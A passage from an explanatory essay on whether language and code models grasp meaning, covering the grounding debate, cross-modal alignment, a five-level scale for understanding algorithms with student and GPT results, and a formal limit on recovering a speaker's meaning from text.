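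Harnad's version concerns the meaning of symbols and allows for a solution. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) restates it as the problem of learning Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more unknown symbols. Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to sensory representations of the things they stand for. Judging a code model by this standard would mean looking at how its developers built and trained it, and its score on a programming test would matter little. Bender and Koller also look at the training data, but they predict failures in behavior too, so a system's mistakes on sensitive enough tests would support them.

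Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that a model needs sensory data for its internal states to refer to things in the world. Connecting words to images inside a model doesn't explain what makes the images about anything. In their view, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and if learning or selection has given it the function of doing so. Having that function makes it possible for the state to be wrong, which correlation alone does not.

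The connection can run through other people. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can talk about it because what we know traces back to people who have. An anonymous correspondent in *Vector Grounding?* (2023), a post on Harnad's blog, compares language models to blind people who learn about the visible world from those who can see. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text gives models this indirect connection, and that training on human ratings for truthfulness can supply the right function because it rewards statements that match the facts. They add that a model could meet both conditions without understanding anything.

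### Søgaard's argument that text is enough

Søgaard goes further and argues that a model can learn what words refer to from text alone. As *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) explains the idea, patterns among things in the world reappear as patterns in which words occur together. For example, "red" is used more like "orange" than like "green" because red looks more like orange. A text model's representations of words may therefore be arranged in nearly the same way as a vision model's representations of images, so that a simple mathematical transformation can match the two. Coelho Mollo and Millière report that Søgaard and colleagues found such transformations between 12 models trained only on text and 14 trained only on images, and that larger models matched better.

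The argument suggests how a learner could rule out the imagined world in which Java's `+` subtracts and its `-` adds. Programmers can write `x + 1` or `1 + x` and get the same result, but `x - 1` and `1 - x` give different results. In the imagined world, the order of the operands would matter for `+` but not for `-`. A learner that already had a separate model of arithmetic could use patterns like this to work out which symbol adds.

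The main reply is that matching structures are too easy to find. Five weather stations ordered by altitude have the same structure as five library books ordered by price, but a list of the stations is not about the books. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore argue that a match cannot establish reference without the right causes and history. They make a possible exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist only of their relations to other expressions.

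Richer structures have fewer accidental matches, which helps Søgaard explain how a learner could find the right match. But this doesn't show that a text model's representations refer to anything before someone finds that match. *A Critique of Cross-modal Vector Space Alignment for Capturing Referential Semantics* (2023) adds that the proposed methods of lining up the two maps bring in meaning from outside. For example, if people supply a few word-picture pairs to start the process, they have already told the system what those words refer to.

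In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) also reject Søgaard's conclusion, which they trace partly to the assumption that wherever there is semantics there is understanding. The matches are good evidence that text contains much of the information needed to connect words to things, but whether that amounts to understanding depends on one's account of understanding.

### Understanding an algorithm by degrees

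In *Does GPT Really Get It?*, Reid and Vempala (2025) define five levels of understanding an algorithm instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. They illustrate the levels with Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others exactly. The method divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is 0. For 24 and 15, the remainders are 9, 6, 3 and 0, and the answer is the last nonzero remainder, 3.

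| Level | Ability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Execution | Get the right answer for simple inputs | Find the greatest common divisor of 24 and 15 |
| 2. Step-by-step evaluation | Show how the algorithm reaches its answer | Do the same for 462 and 948, showing each step |
| 3. Representation | Give instructions that work for any input | Write the method as a function |
| 4. Exemplification or explanation | Find an input with a given property, or explain the method to a particular audience | Find the number below 55 that needs the most steps when paired with 55 |
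| 5. Extrapolation or counterfactual reasoning | Work out the effect of changing the method or its input | Decide whether doubling the larger number always adds divisions |

The Level 4 answer is 34, which takes eight divisions. The Level 5 claim is false, since 3 and 2 take two divisions but 6 and 2 take only one. Reid and Vempala note that a fixed script could pass the first three levels, so writing correct code for a well-known algorithm is not yet evidence of deep understanding.

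The study tested students on Euclid's algorithm or on the Ford-Fulkerson algorithm, which finds how much can flow through a network of limited capacity. It excluded people who didn't claim to understand the algorithm or who left most of the survey blank, which left 23 students. Their scores fell steadily from Level 1 to Level 5, and doctoral students beat undergraduates at the top two levels, as expected if the scale measures depth of understanding.

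GPT-4 scored close to the doctoral students overall, but the students scored higher at Level 5. The models were better at writing code than at carrying out the algorithm on a given input, while the students were better at carrying it out. Code for both algorithms is common in public repositories, which may explain the difference.

Some of the models' mistakes were unlike the students'. One question asked for a network on which Ford-Fulkerson would add flow along exactly six paths. Of nine students, six described a network with six parallel paths and three didn't try. None of the networks the GPT models produced needed six paths. On another question, GPT-3.5 tried to disprove a true statement and wrote that 2 was "not equal to gcd(4, 6) = 2".

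These models are now old, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which supplied the main ideas for a new spanning-tree algorithm, can clearly reason about algorithms at a much higher level. The scale is still useful because it defines what would count for or against a system reaching each level. A system could reach Level 5 for `mean` and Level 2 for a compiler, and we wouldn't need to give it an overall verdict. But the tests measure only answers, so Block could imagine a table that passed all five levels. Reid and Vempala reply that their calculation questions used random values and were almost certainly new to the models. This makes it unlikely that the models relied on a real table, but it doesn't rule out Block's imaginary one.

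### Is code a special case?

Reid and Vempala also suggest that the argument about form and meaning may not carry over from language to algorithms, because code and examples may show a computer everything there is to an algorithm.

In a later summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that in formally constrained domains such as board games, where tracking the board helps a model predict legal moves, prediction alone may ground the model's internal states. Programs seem similar, since tracking a variable helps a model predict the expected value in a test. The case is clearer after reinforcement learning on code, because the behavior of the model's programs has helped shape its internal states. This looks like the learning history their account requires.

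Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model with access to images still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns of pixels. The same should hold for a model with access to program outputs, so on their view, giving a finished model an interpreter would not be enough to make its states about execution. To decide whether a code model's states are about execution, researchers would need to know whether training had shaped those states to track execution and whether the states affected the model's answers.

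Even then, the link would extend only to what the computer does. The 5 in `late_fee` represents dollars that a borrower owes, and the list passed to `mean` holds temperatures measured outdoors. Running `mean` on a reading of 31 degrees shows what the program does with the number, but not whether the air was that warm or sunlight had heated the sensor. For dollars, borrowers and weather, a code model depends on the same indirect links through human language and feedback as any other language model.

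Requests also depend on circumstances that their wording leaves out. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, proved a limit on how often any system can recover a speaker's meaning M from an utterance U alone. If there are n possible meanings, the chance p of getting the right one satisfies

p ≤ 1 − (H(M|U) − H₂(p)) / log₂(n − 1)

H(M|U) is the number of bits of uncertainty about the meaning that remain once the system has the utterance, and H₂(p) is the uncertainty of an event with probability p. Suppose everyone who wants an averaging function asks for it in the same words, but half want zero for an empty list, a quarter want a message and a quarter want a crash. Then H(M|U) is 1.5 bits, n is 3, and no amount of training can raise p above 50%, which the system can reach by always choosing zero.

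Cheng and Cotterell split the uncertainty into two parts:

H(M|U) = H(M|U, C) + I(M; C|U)

C is the context, the first term is the uncertainty that remains once the context is known, and the second is the uncertainty that the context removes. If shop owners always want zero, teachers always want a message and programmers always want a crash, knowing who is asking removes all 1.5 bits of uncertainty.

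In a test of this limit, models had to identify the pronoun from a single line of subtitles from Chinese television, where speakers often leave pronouns out. A rule that copied the pronoun if it was there and otherwise guessed "I" was right 85% of the time. Models with up to 14 billion parameters did little better. The theoretical limit was about 93%.

The theorem is less damaging to code models than the paper's title suggests. It applies equally to a human programmer who has only the request. It also covers only a single utterance without its context, which by definition includes earlier conversation. Some of that context may be in the repository. If the repository doesn't show whether the library charges fees in August, an agent can ask the librarian.
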